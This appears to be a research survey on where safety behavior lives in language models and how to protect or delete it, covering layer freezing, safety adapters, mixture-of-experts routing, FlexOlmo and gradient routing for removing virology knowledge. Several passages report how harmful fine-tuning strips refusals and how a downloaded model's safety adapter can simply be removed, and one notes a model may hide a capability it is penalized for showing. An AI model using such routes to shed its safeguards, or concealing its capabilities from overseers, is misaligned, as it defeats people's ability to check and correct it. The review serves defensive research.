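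Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples reduced refusals from above 90% to nearly zero in all six models by changing the layers that were not frozen. Lee and colleagues also tested freezing the published safety bands in the four models used by Li, Yao and colleagues. After the harmful fine-tuning, these models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, and freezing the published band worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

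Freezing did help when harmful examples were rare. When five of a hundred training examples were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B with its lower layers frozen learned its new task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. With fifteen harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Counting refusals somewhat understates the benefit. In the test with a hundred harmful examples, a separate safety classifier rated the frozen models' answers as less harmful on average. Many of these answers included a legal or ethical warning without explicitly refusing.

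Lee and colleagues conclude that finding where a behavior is computed is not enough to defend it, and they propose five checks. The evaluator should test the defense against an attacker who knows about it, report how much harmful data it withstands, measure over-refusal, and compare the defense with an equally large intervention chosen without regard to safety. The defender should also have an observable sign that the protection has failed. The published band of layers failed the comparison with layers elsewhere in the model.

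Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue against freezing individual weights, because a behavior usually depends on combinations of them. Suppose part of a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and harmful prompts always give x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the response to them is w₁ + w₂. If a developer freezes only w₁, training can still change this response through w₂. Freezing the sum w₁ + w₂ keeps the response fixed but lets the difference w₁ − w₂ change, so the layer can still learn a new response to an input such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1.

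Their method, WSR-Tune, looks for such combinations in a real model. It runs harmful prompts and refusals through the model and finds the main directions of the activations entering each layer. It then rewrites the layer's weights in terms of those directions:

new coefficients = W × U

where W is the weight matrix and the columns of U are the directions. Each coefficient is a combination of original weights. WSR-Tune calculates how strongly the loss on safety examples depends on each coefficient, freezes the most important ones, and trains the rest. Because it freezes a fixed share in each layer, only the ranking of the gradients matters, so its protection does not weaken when all of them are small, as that of elastic weight consolidation does.

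Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of freezing on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on a new task:

| What stays frozen | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the new coefficients | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of the new coefficients protected refusals better than freezing half of the original weights, so the change of coordinates clearly helps. In a deep network, however, freezing the sum in the example preserves the response to harmful prompts only while those prompts still produce x₁ = x₂ = 1. Changes in earlier layers can alter those values, and later layers can cancel the response. Fine-tuning on an ordinary new task is also a much easier test of the protection than fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples.

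*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes constraining the model's outputs instead of its weights. Its method, PACT, keeps the model's confidence in the tokens that matter for refusal close to the original level, and lets training on the new task mostly determine the other tokens. Any weight can change as long as the probabilities of the refusal-related tokens stay about the same on the training data.

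### A separate adapter for safety

Freezing and neuron selection start from a model whose ordinary training has already mixed safety with everything else. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead keep safety in separate weights from the beginning. Their adapter runs alongside a base model and reads its activations without changing the model's weights or internal calculations.

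In its simpler form, the adapter is a classifier that flags unsafe prompts or responses. Krishna and colleagues scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their best adapter is a much smaller copy of the base model with connections from every layer. These were the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model:

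| Classifier | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe responses | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Best adapter | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate 7B model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The adapter adds less than 1% to the computation, while the separate 7B model doubles it. Reusing the base model's activations helps most with hallucinations (content the model made up).

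The adapter can also change what the model writes. The base model and the adapter each give every possible next token a score, and the system mixes the two:

output = softmax(λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × adapter scores)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that after a harmful request, the base model gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "Sorry" a score of 2, while the adapter gives them 0 and 5. If these are the only two options, the probability of "Sorry" is 12% at λ = 1, 82% at λ = 0.5 and over 99% at λ = 0. The developer can adjust λ without retraining.

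Using the adapter on every request would make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Krishna and colleagues therefore combined the two forms, so that the classifier switches on the safety adapter only for prompts it labels unsafe. This improved safety by 93% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and kept 98% of the performance on MTBench, a test of general conversation and instruction following. Performance fell by 8 percentage points less than with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

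A developer can update such an adapter without retraining the base model, and can run the system with and without it to see what it contributes. But if the classifier misses a harmful request, a base model without safety training answers it. Fine-tuning the base model also changes its activations, so the adapter may no longer process them correctly.

### Keeping a router stable

In a mixture of experts, safety can also depend on which experts the router picks. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) attributes much of the damage from harmful fine-tuning to drift in the router. After fine-tuning, the router sends harmful requests to different experts than it did in the original safety-trained model. The proposed method, SafeMoE, penalizes the difference between the old and new routing on harmful requests. These were the harmfulness scores on a set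 of harmful requests, where lower is safer:

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of four other defenses | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.3 | 79.7 | 21.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 8.7 | 33.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 5.7 | 83.0 | 31.0 | 3.3 |

SafeMoE also worked when fine-tuning could change every weight in OLMoE, including those of the experts. When the task was summarizing conversations, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 0 to 58.0, while SafeMoE limited the rise to 2.0. The model learned the task equally well with SafeMoE, and training took only 2.3% longer. Harmful fine-tuning of this model seems to have worked mainly by redirecting requests to different experts, even though the experts could also change.

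However, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that ordinary safety training can teach a router to avoid unsafe experts without making those experts safer. When the researchers restored the original routing after such training, most of the safety gains disappeared. They propose keeping the routing fixed while retraining the unsafe experts, and only then adjusting the router. Keeping the router stable is therefore most useful if the experts are already safe.

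### Hosted and downloaded models

These constraints work only when the developer controls the training, such as when a company fine-tunes models for its customers. The evidence from Lee and colleagues suggests that freezing weights helps protect against accidents in this setting, such as a few harmful examples in a large customer file. It is much less effective against customers who choose how much harmful data to include. But the company can also inspect the data, mix in safety examples, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. NeST also fits this setting, as a repair after each customer's fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues explicitly assume that outsiders can only send prompts to the model, not see or change its weights.

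Someone who has downloaded the model can train it without these constraints, or remove a separate safety adapter and run the base model alone. Protection for downloaded models has to be part of the weights and survive training that the developer does not control. Lee and colleagues point to other research with this aim, which changes the original safety training to make it harder to undo with later fine-tuning.

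### Easier to inspect, or easier to lose?

A developer who knows where safety behavior is located can monitor that part of the network. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* describes a safeguard based on the activations of safety neurons. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) instead compares how safety-sensitive layers represent each training example to find apparently harmless data that would weaken refusals. Removing that data before fine-tuning reduces the damage. Unlike a freeze, neither use requires the location to contain everything responsible for safety.

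Monitoring can still give false reassurance, because a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the original models' activations to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. After fine-tuning had removed the refusals, the classifier still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.995. It did almost as well on models that had never had safety training, which complicates the claim that safety layers exist because of safety training. Pretraining seems to teach much of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, while safety training teaches the model to act on it.

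Wei and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a model's safety depends on few weights. In Llama-2 chat models, the weights important for safety but not for general ability made up about 3% of the total. The researchers suggest using this sparsity to measure how brittle a model's safety is, and integrating safety more closely with general abilities. Closer integration would make safety harder to cut out of the weights without damaging the rest of the model, but it would also make the safety weights harder for the developer to identify and check. It might not help much against fine-tuning, which can remove refusals even when the weights identified as important for safety stay frozen.

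Even a perfect map of the refusal mechanism would cover only part of what people mean by safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accepts that some refusal behavior may be modular but argues that this does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Honesty, for example, affects answers to harmless questions, which a refusal mechanism should leave unchanged.

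## DEMix and FlexOlmo: experts trained on separate bodies of data

Freezing and neuron selection start from a network trained on all its data together. A developer can instead divide the data first and train a separate set of weights on each part, then delete any set later. The drawback is that the sets have to work together as one model even though none of them can learn from another's data.

In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer splits the data into shards, trains an independent model on each, and combines the models' predictions. As Cloud and colleagues note, dropping one model robustly removes what it learned. The developer can also retrain that model without the unwanted examples. With 20 shards, removing one example takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But removing 20 examples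 scattered at random means retraining about 13 of the models on average, and a subject such as virology would appear in every shard. Sorting the data into shards by subject would solve this, but each model would still learn from only a small part of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model.

### DEMix: one expert per domain

DEMix layers, which Gururangan and colleagues also introduced in 2021, separate only part of the network by domain, or type of text. In each layer, several experts of equal size replace the single MLP, with one expert for each domain. A document's domain label, rather than a learned router, determines which expert processes it, and the other experts neither run nor receive gradients. The rest of the network, including the attention heads, learns from all the data.

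To remove a domain, the developer switches off its expert and lets another one process the text. Gururangan and colleagues approximated a language model that had never trained on the domain this way. This was an early sign that a developer could choose where a language model stores a body of knowledge and then delete it. The match can't be exact, even in principle, because the shared weights also learned from the domain and stay in the model.

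Later comparisons found two conditions in which DEMix does badly. Roland and colleagues tested it against their own method, GRAM, which adds small removable modules to a large shared network. They used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, such as alien encounters, had their own experts, and the other 44 formed the core. The scores are compute ratios, so 0.25 means that the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after a quarter of its training.

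| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DEMix has the lowest scores on the removed topics, but only because it scores poorly on everything. It did no better on topics whose experts were switched on than on those whose experts were off. Roland and colleagues explain that each expert has to learn the basics of the language separately, and an expert for a rare topic has few stories to learn from. This accounts for the poor scores on the kept topics better than those on the core, whose expert saw 44 of the 48 topics. Roland and colleagues also criticize making all experts the same size, which gives a small topic as much capacity as the core.

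The other condition is that some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands formed the forget set. Each layer had a forget expert and a retain expert. They labeled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary ones. Unless every forest story was labeled, deleting the forget expert made the model better at predicting forest stories.

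For example, when half of the forest stories have labels, the forget expert trains on 10% of all the stories, and the retain expert trains on the other 90%, including the unlabeled forest stories. Both experts see the same number of forest stories, but the retain expert gets nine times as much training overall. It becomes the better model of forest stories, so deleting the forget expert improves performance on them.

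Only one expert runs at a time, so the forget expert cannot help predict an unlabeled forest story, even if it has already learned about forests. The retain expert has to learn about forests itself. This is a serious weakness for removing dangerous knowledge, because hazardous text is hard to label completely.

### FlexOlmo: experts that train apart and work together

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, address the problem of small domains by starting every expert from a capable general model. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and their aim is to let organizations contribute to a language model without handing over their data. A hospital, for example, may be unable to share its records but willing to share weights trained on them. The method has four steps:

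1. Train an ordinary model on public data.
2. Give each data owner a copy. The owner turns it into a mixture with two experts in each layer, both starting as copies of the public model's MLP.
3. Freeze the public expert and all the shared weights, including the attention heads. Train only the new expert and its entry in the router on the owner's data.
4. Collect the new experts from all the owners and put them beside the public expert in one model.

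Owners train their experts separately, but they train each one to work with the same frozen public expert and attention heads, which keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller version with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8.

Joining the routers is harder, because a router normally learns by comparing all the experts on all the data. FlexOlmo gives each expert its own list of numbers, r, and computes

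score of expert i = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where x is the token's current activation and bᵢ is a fixed adjustment. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and the softmax of the scores determines how much each contributes. To get a starting value for r, the owner runs 1,000 documents through a separate model that turns each document into a list of numbers, and averages the results. Training then adjusts r along with the expert. The joined router is simply all these lists stacked into a matrix.

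During training, the router chooses only between the new expert and the public one, so it could learn to send any technical text to a math expert, including text that a code expert would handle better. To discourage this, bᵢ is negative for every owner's expert, so a token goes to that expert only if it suits the expert clearly better than the public one. This raised the average score in the smaller version by about a point.

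The full model has eight experts, four of which process each token. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion per token, compared with 7 billion for the public model. The public model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Shi and colleagues then trained seven experts for 50 billion tokens each, on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit posts. These collections, which only simulate private data, range from 202 billion tokens of creative writing to 10 billion from Reddit, so the Reddit expert went through its data about five times.

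| Test | Public model | Matching expert as a separate model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo keeps most of what the specialists can do, while each specialist alone is much worse outside its own field. The code expert scores 29.5 on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, while FlexOlmo scores 60.4. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the table work out to 24%.

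Keeping the data apart does reduce performance. In the four-expert comparison, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after some extra tuning of the router. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same computation, which was enough to cover only half the data. With twice the computation, it trained on all the data and scored 51.5.

### What an owner takes back

The host withdraws a body of data by deleting the expert trained on it and the matching row of the router, without retraining anything. Suppose the public, math and news experts contribute 50%, 30% and 20% to the output for a token. If the host deletes the news expert, the softmax gives the public expert 62.5% and the math expert 37.5%. Ai2 (2025) promises in its newsletter that data owners "can decide when their data is active in the model."

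This removal is more complete than in DEMix because the owner's data never changed any shared weight. The optional router tuning is a small exception. It uses only public documents, but a classifier selects those that most resemble each owner's data, and the tuning adjusts every expert's row in the router. The other experts' rows could therefore keep a faint trace of what the removed data was like. Skipping the tuning avoids this but lowers the full model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

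Shi and colleagues tested the withdrawal of data by removing the news expert. News writing got worse, and performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This was an easy test, however, because the public model, trained without the news collection, already scored 76.0 on news writing, only 4.7 points below FlexOlmo. Removing the math or code expert would have shown more clearly whether removing an expert also removes the ability, since the public model could do almost nothing in those areas.

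It might not always do so. As a separate model, the math expert scores 15.8 on the code tests, not far below the code expert's 21.0. If the code's owner withdrew it, FlexOlmo might keep much of its coding ability, because the math expert learned some of the same skills from other data. The owner would have no cause to object, since their files would no longer affect the model, but a developer trying to remove a dangerous capability would have failed.

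A model can reproduce some of an expert's training text while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues tested this by prompting each model with the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the math collection and generating ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for the math expert as a separate model and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included. The public model, which had not trained on the collection, reached 0.1% by completing predictable passages. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any single example can affect the weights. Deleting the expert does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

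A developer could use the same design for hazardous knowledge by filtering it out of the public data and training a removable expert on it. Shi and colleagues suggest something similar for toxic text, which is useful for research on detecting toxicity but unwanted in a public chatbot. Deletion would work only as well as the filter. If the filter missed some virology papers, the public expert would be trained on them and would retain what it learned after the virology expert was removed, much as unlabeled forest stories ended up in DEMix's retain expert.

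### Separate experts for later training

FlexOlmo's clean separation depends on freezing the shared weights, but freezing them works less well after pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the later stages, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Their method, BAR (branch-adapt-route), adds experts for math, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

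With the shared weights frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, almost the same as a model without the training. The special tokens that mark a tool call were new to the model, and it could not learn them while its embeddings and output layer were frozen. Unfreezing those layers raised the score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, made no progress on math until the attention heads could change too. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared weights at each stage. It averages the resulting versions of those weights when it joins the experts, and trains a new router on a small sample of the data.

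The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests. Repeating the later training on all the data together gave 47.8, and repeating an earlier stage as well gave 50.5. Developers can also replace one expert at a time. A better code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and lowered the safety score by only 0.3 points.

But the averaged weights contain something from every expert whose training changed them, so deleting an expert no longer removes everything learned from its data. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and replacing experts, not removing them. Their results still give some idea of how much safe behavior the safety expert holds:

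| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 51.3 |
| With math expert | 69.5 |
| With math and code experts | 72.4 |
| With math, code and tool-use experts | 74.9 |
| With all four, including safety | 94.0 |

More than half of the improvement came before the safety expert was added. That gain probably came from the general instruction data that Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's training to preserve its conversational ability. After instruction training, the math expert scored 72.7 on safety with that data and 43.2 without it. Training a separate expert on the safety examples therefore did not confine all of the safe behavior to that expert.

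The separation may still protect what the safety expert does learn. Reinforcement learning on math and code usually comes after safety training and can erode it. BAR keeps math and code training away from the safety expert and scores 94.0 on safety, compared with 92.8 and 90.4 for the two retrained models. This advantage is modest, and it was measured after the developer's own training, not after an attempt to remove the refusals.

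### Whether experts specialize by subject on their own

All these methods need someone to sort the data. Most of the evidence suggests that an ordinary mixture of experts does not separate knowledge by subject into different experts during training. If it did, the developer's work would be much easier, because they would only have to find the virology expert and delete it. Roland and colleagues cite OpenMoE, an early open model that Xue and colleagues described in 2024, as evidence that learned routers do not reliably separate domains.

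Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, looked at what the router sorts by instead. They trained an ordinary mixture with 128 experts per layer on a trillion tokens, then grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts that processed them. The groups were mostly types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A virology paper contains all of these, so its tokens go to experts throughout the model. They also compared expert use across 24 subject areas and found similar patterns for most pairs.

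Other recent studies support this. According to Wang and colleagues, Chaudhari and colleagues found specialization in only a tiny subset of experts. Another 2026 study by Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggests that apparent specialization may largely reflect the geometry of the model's activations, which is hard to interpret in terms of subjects.

Part of the cause seems to be a standard training penalty for using the experts unevenly. Developers usually calculate it over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of a single document toward many different experts.

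EMO changes this without using subject labels. For each document, the router averages its scores for each expert over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts, and each token can use only experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents. The penalty for uneven use is calculated across many documents at once, so different documents can still use different experts. Since most documents stay on one subject, experts that are used together come to specialize in the same subject. The resulting groups included health and medicine, US politics, and film and book reviews.

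Wang and colleagues tested the groups by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleting the rest:

| Share of experts kept | Drop in accuracy, ordinary mixture | Drop in accuracy, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 12.5% | 15 points | 3 points |

The full EMO model performed about as well as the ordinary one, though it scored slightly lower on some tests, such as grade-school math problems (12.0 versus 13.9). Wang and colleagues suggest that, instead of filtering the data, a developer could switch off the biomedical experts where misuse is a risk, but they did not test this.

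Keeping only one group of experts can show that the group is enough for its subject, but not that the rest of the model lacks knowledge of the subject, which is what removal requires. EMO's shared attention heads, and the one expert in each layer that processes every token, also learn from biomedical text. The groups are also broad, so deleting the experts for health and medicine would remove much harmless knowledge along with anything about dangerous viruses. To remove something narrower, a developer still has to label the hazardous text and needs a method that works when some labels are missing.

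## Gradient routing: sending chosen data to chosen weights

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in October 2024 as a way to store a capability in chosen weights even when only some of the relevant data is labeled. The current line of work on designated weights began with this method. The whole network processes every example, unlike in DEMix, and the developer restricts only which parts learn from it.

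Gradient routing lets the model learn an unwanted capability but aims to confine it to designated weights, which the developer then deletes or monitors. Alex Turner, who supervised Cloud and colleagues, said in a talk: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." If a developer instead penalizes the model for showing the capability, the model may keep it and stop showing it only where the penalty applies. Gradient routing leaves the training objective unchanged, so the model gains nothing by hiding what it can do.

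### Masking the backward pass

A network's calculation is a series of steps in which each number depends on earlier ones and the loss comes last. Backpropagation goes through the steps in reverse. For each number v, it takes every later number u that depends directly on v, and multiplies the derivative of the loss at u by how much u changes with v. The derivative at v is the sum of these products. Gradient routing adds one more factor, α:

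D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here D is the routed derivative, which starts at 1 for the loss. The developer can choose a different α for each connection and each example. If every α is 1, the result is ordinary backpropagation. Suppose v affects two later numbers, which contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to its derivative. Normally D(v) is 0.8. If α is 0 on the first connection, D(v) is 0.2. If α is −1 there, D(v) is −0.4, so the weights that produce v move in the direction that increases the loss.

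Cloud and colleagues implement this with one line of code in the forward pass:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the output of a layer, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the model's prediction does not change, but the gradient stops wherever the mask is 0. The extra computation is negligible because the developer masks only a few layers and usually needs just one mask for each group of examples.

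In all their experiments, Cloud and colleagues masked the outputs of layers or neurons, which had two side effects. Earlier weights that act through a masked neuron lose that part of their gradient, so they learn as if the neuron did not affect the answer. The weights that carry the neuron's output back into the residual stream can still learn from the forget data. Shilov and colleagues later avoided both problems by masking the gradients of the weights.

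### Absorption

A developer with good labels could filter the data instead. The main argument for gradient routing is that it may also work on examples the labels miss.

Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂ and the right answer is 1. The designated weight is w₂, w₁ stands for the rest of the network, and both start at 0. Labeled examples update only w₂, which rises to 0.9. Unlabeled examples of the same kind can then update both weights. The remaining error is 0.1 instead of 1, so the first unlabeled example's gradient on w₁ is only a tenth of what it would have been at the start. If training on unlabeled examples continues until the error is gone, the weights rise equally, to 0.05 and 0.95. Deleting w₂ then reduces the output from 1 to 0.05, which removes nearly everything the network learned.

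Data filtering would do much worse here. It would discard the labeled examples and train the network on the unlabeled ones, which are enough to bring the output to 1.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

1. Training on the labeled examples creates features in the designated weights that are useful for a broader task.
2. These features also help predict related, unlabeled examples, which reduces the error on them.
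3. The rest of the network therefore has little reason to learn the same features.

The second step requires the designated weights to be active on the unlabeled examples. If w₂ were switched off on those examples, w₁ would have to rise to 1 by itself, as happened with DEMix's retain expert. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by two of the same researchers, warns that adding a gate to the designated part can cause the same problem. If the gate closes on unlabeled hazardous text, the rest of the network has to learn that text.

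The example favors the method because w₂ gets a long head start. If labeled and unlabeled examples alternate from the beginning, w₂ receives twice as many updates as w₁. It ends at 2/3 and w₁ at 1/3, so deleting w₂ leaves a third of what the network learned. In a deeper network, however, a head start can grow. Suppose each path has two weights in a row, so that the output is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The gradient of u₂ is then proportional to v₂, and a stronger path learns faster. If the designated path contributes 0.9 and the other path 0.01, with the two weights in each path equal, further training on unlabeled examples brings the contributions to about 0.989 and 0.011.

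Cloud and colleagues also suggest that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it, but they did not measure this directly. Shilov and colleagues later compared gradient sizes in a different model and found that unlabeled forget examples mainly updated the designated weights.

### An encoding split in two

The first experiment tested whether gradient routing could divide information inside a network. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. Its encoder compressed each image into 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructed the image from them. Images of digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. Two penalties, mainly one on the size of the 32 numbers, encouraged the halves to specialize.

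To check the split, they trained two more decoders, called certificates, each to reconstruct all the digits from one half of the encoding. Training the certificates did not change the encoder. If a certificate fails on digits that the main decoder can reconstruct, information about those digits is hard to extract from that half. The information may still be there, because a more powerful decoder might succeed.

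The table gives the average error per pixel of the certificate for the bottom half. Pixel values range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

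With both routing and penalties, the certificate reconstructed digits 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blurry image for all digits from 0 to 4. Routing alone did not produce a useful split, because the certificate failed on every digit.

The network trained only on digits 5 to 9 shows that filtering out data may not stop a network from encoding it. The network never saw a 0 or a 3, yet a certificate could reconstruct them from its encoding as accurately as the digits the network had trained on. The strokes in an 8 are also useful for drawing a 3. But adding a size penalty to this filtered training separated the digits nearly as well as gradient routing did, so the experiment does not show that routing is necessary. Gradient routing did have the advantage of producing one model that could handle all ten digits.

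Cloud and colleagues obtained similar numbers for most other ways of dividing the digits, and could split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit. They also split the internal features of an image classifier with 100 classes, such as otters and castles. The separation was again strong, but the classifier became significantly less accurate. Their limited checks suggested that the routing contributed more to this drop than the penalty did.

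### One token, one dimension

Cloud and colleagues next tested for absorption in a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Wherever the next token in the training text was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 through every dimension of the residual stream except the first. The model trained normally on all other tokens.

They then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's unembedding weights aligned with that dimension. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The list of 300 tokens also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds further down, along with apparently unrelated tokens such as "timeout" and "villain". They had routed only "California", so the dimension seems to have come to represent related concepts too.

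Shifting this one number by −30 after layer 10 also turned the model's output toward California and other states, whereas steering a model usually requires changing many dimensions at once. Four of the five published samples mentioned California, including one that began, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." The fifth was about the nervous system.

The list of related tokens is weaker evidence of absorption than it may seem, because language models ordinarily represent related words in similar ways. Routing "California" to one dimension might therefore also put "Oregon" there without changing how the model organizes its knowledge of states. *Selective modularity* leaves open whether gradient routing sometimes changes a network's structure and sometimes only selects one of several equivalent ways to represent the same things. Cloud and colleagues also did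 not delete the dimension to see what the model would lose.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues combined routing with deletion to remove a subject from a language model. They called the method Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) and developed it on the children's stories they also used to test DEMix, again with the forest stories as the forget set. The model had 28 million parameters and eight layers.

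1. **Expand.** Add 64 new MLP neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** Train the whole model from scratch. On selected tokens in forget stories, reduce or reverse the gradients through the original neurons in those layers, and let the new neurons learn normally. On retain stories, let everything learn normally.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. Usually one or two steps are enough.

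They chose MLP neurons because earlier research had found factual knowledge there and because deleting designated attention heads hurt the model's performance on the retain stories more than deleting designated neurons did.

The method routes a token more strongly the more typical that token is of the forget set. The word "tree" appeared only in forget stories, so the method multiplied its gradient through the original neurons by −0.75, which trained them to predict the word worse. For "bird", which was about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, the multiplier was about 0.27. For "room", it was 1, so training on that word was unchanged.

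As in the DEMix test, Cloud and colleagues labeled different shares of the forest stories. After removal, they fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories to measure how much performance returned. Whenever some labels were missing, ERA raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering, RMU or DEMix did, both before and after this fine-tuning. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing lost almost no performance when those neurons were deleted, so it was the routing that concentrated knowledge in them.

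With complete labels, ERA had no such advantage, and data filtering resisted relearning best. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage ERA did to the model, ERA only matched RMU in the relearning test, although combining the two worked better than either alone. On these results, filtering is the better choice for a developer who can label all the data, unless they also want a version of the model that keeps the capability.

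The loss on retain stories also rose, and it rose more when the method routed more of the data. The ERA model's writing samples contain broken language. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained only on retain stories wrote fluently but showed no knowledge of what an oak tree is: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The ERA model wrote, "So one day it got a yummy." Even when the opening was about a kind girl named Lily, one of the ERA model's two samples included the phrase "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". The higher loss on forest stories therefore probably reflects some broken language as well as lost knowledge of forests.

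Cloud and colleagues also considered whether the higher loss came from suppressed keywords. The original neurons learn to make words like "tree" less likely while the new neurons learn the opposite, so deleting the new neurons might leave those words suppressed. Preliminary measurements suggest that this was not the main cause. Compared with the model trained only on retain stories, the ERA model had a higher loss on the unrouted forest-story tokens and a lower loss on the routed ones. These results do not rule out damaged grammar.

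### Removing virology from a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "COVID", "RNA", "virus", "pathogens" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and about half of the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. The multiplier for the other neurons in those layers was practically zero, so here the method blocked learning in those neurons without reversing it.

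After deleting the designated neurons, they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps to repair it. They then trained it for 20 steps on two of the virology papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached on others. These were the changes in loss compared with the model before deletion:

| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
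| Virology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Leaving out the routed tokens hardly changed the result. As expected from absorption, the model had become worse at predicting virology papers in general, not just at producing the 20 tokens. This is encouraging because a list of 20 tokens is a crude way to label a field of science.

However, the deletion initially did more damage to general text than to virology, so the neurons held much more than virology. The gap appeared only after the repair, which used about 4 million tokens of general text, while the virology retraining used two papers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect unequal retraining. The gap is also small. A rise of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next token in virology text about 17% less probability on average, compared with 3% less in general text. Such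 a model could still retain a lot of virology knowledge. Cloud and colleagues report no WMDP quiz scores for this model and no comparison with a model trained on filtered data, either of which would have shown more clearly how much it had lost.

### Entangled capabilities

Abilities can become entangled because they rely on shared knowledge, but according to Cloud and colleagues, a network may also tend to learn two abilities together even when it could learn them separately. In their post about the work, they call attempts to separate such abilities an "uphill battle" that reduces the model's performance.

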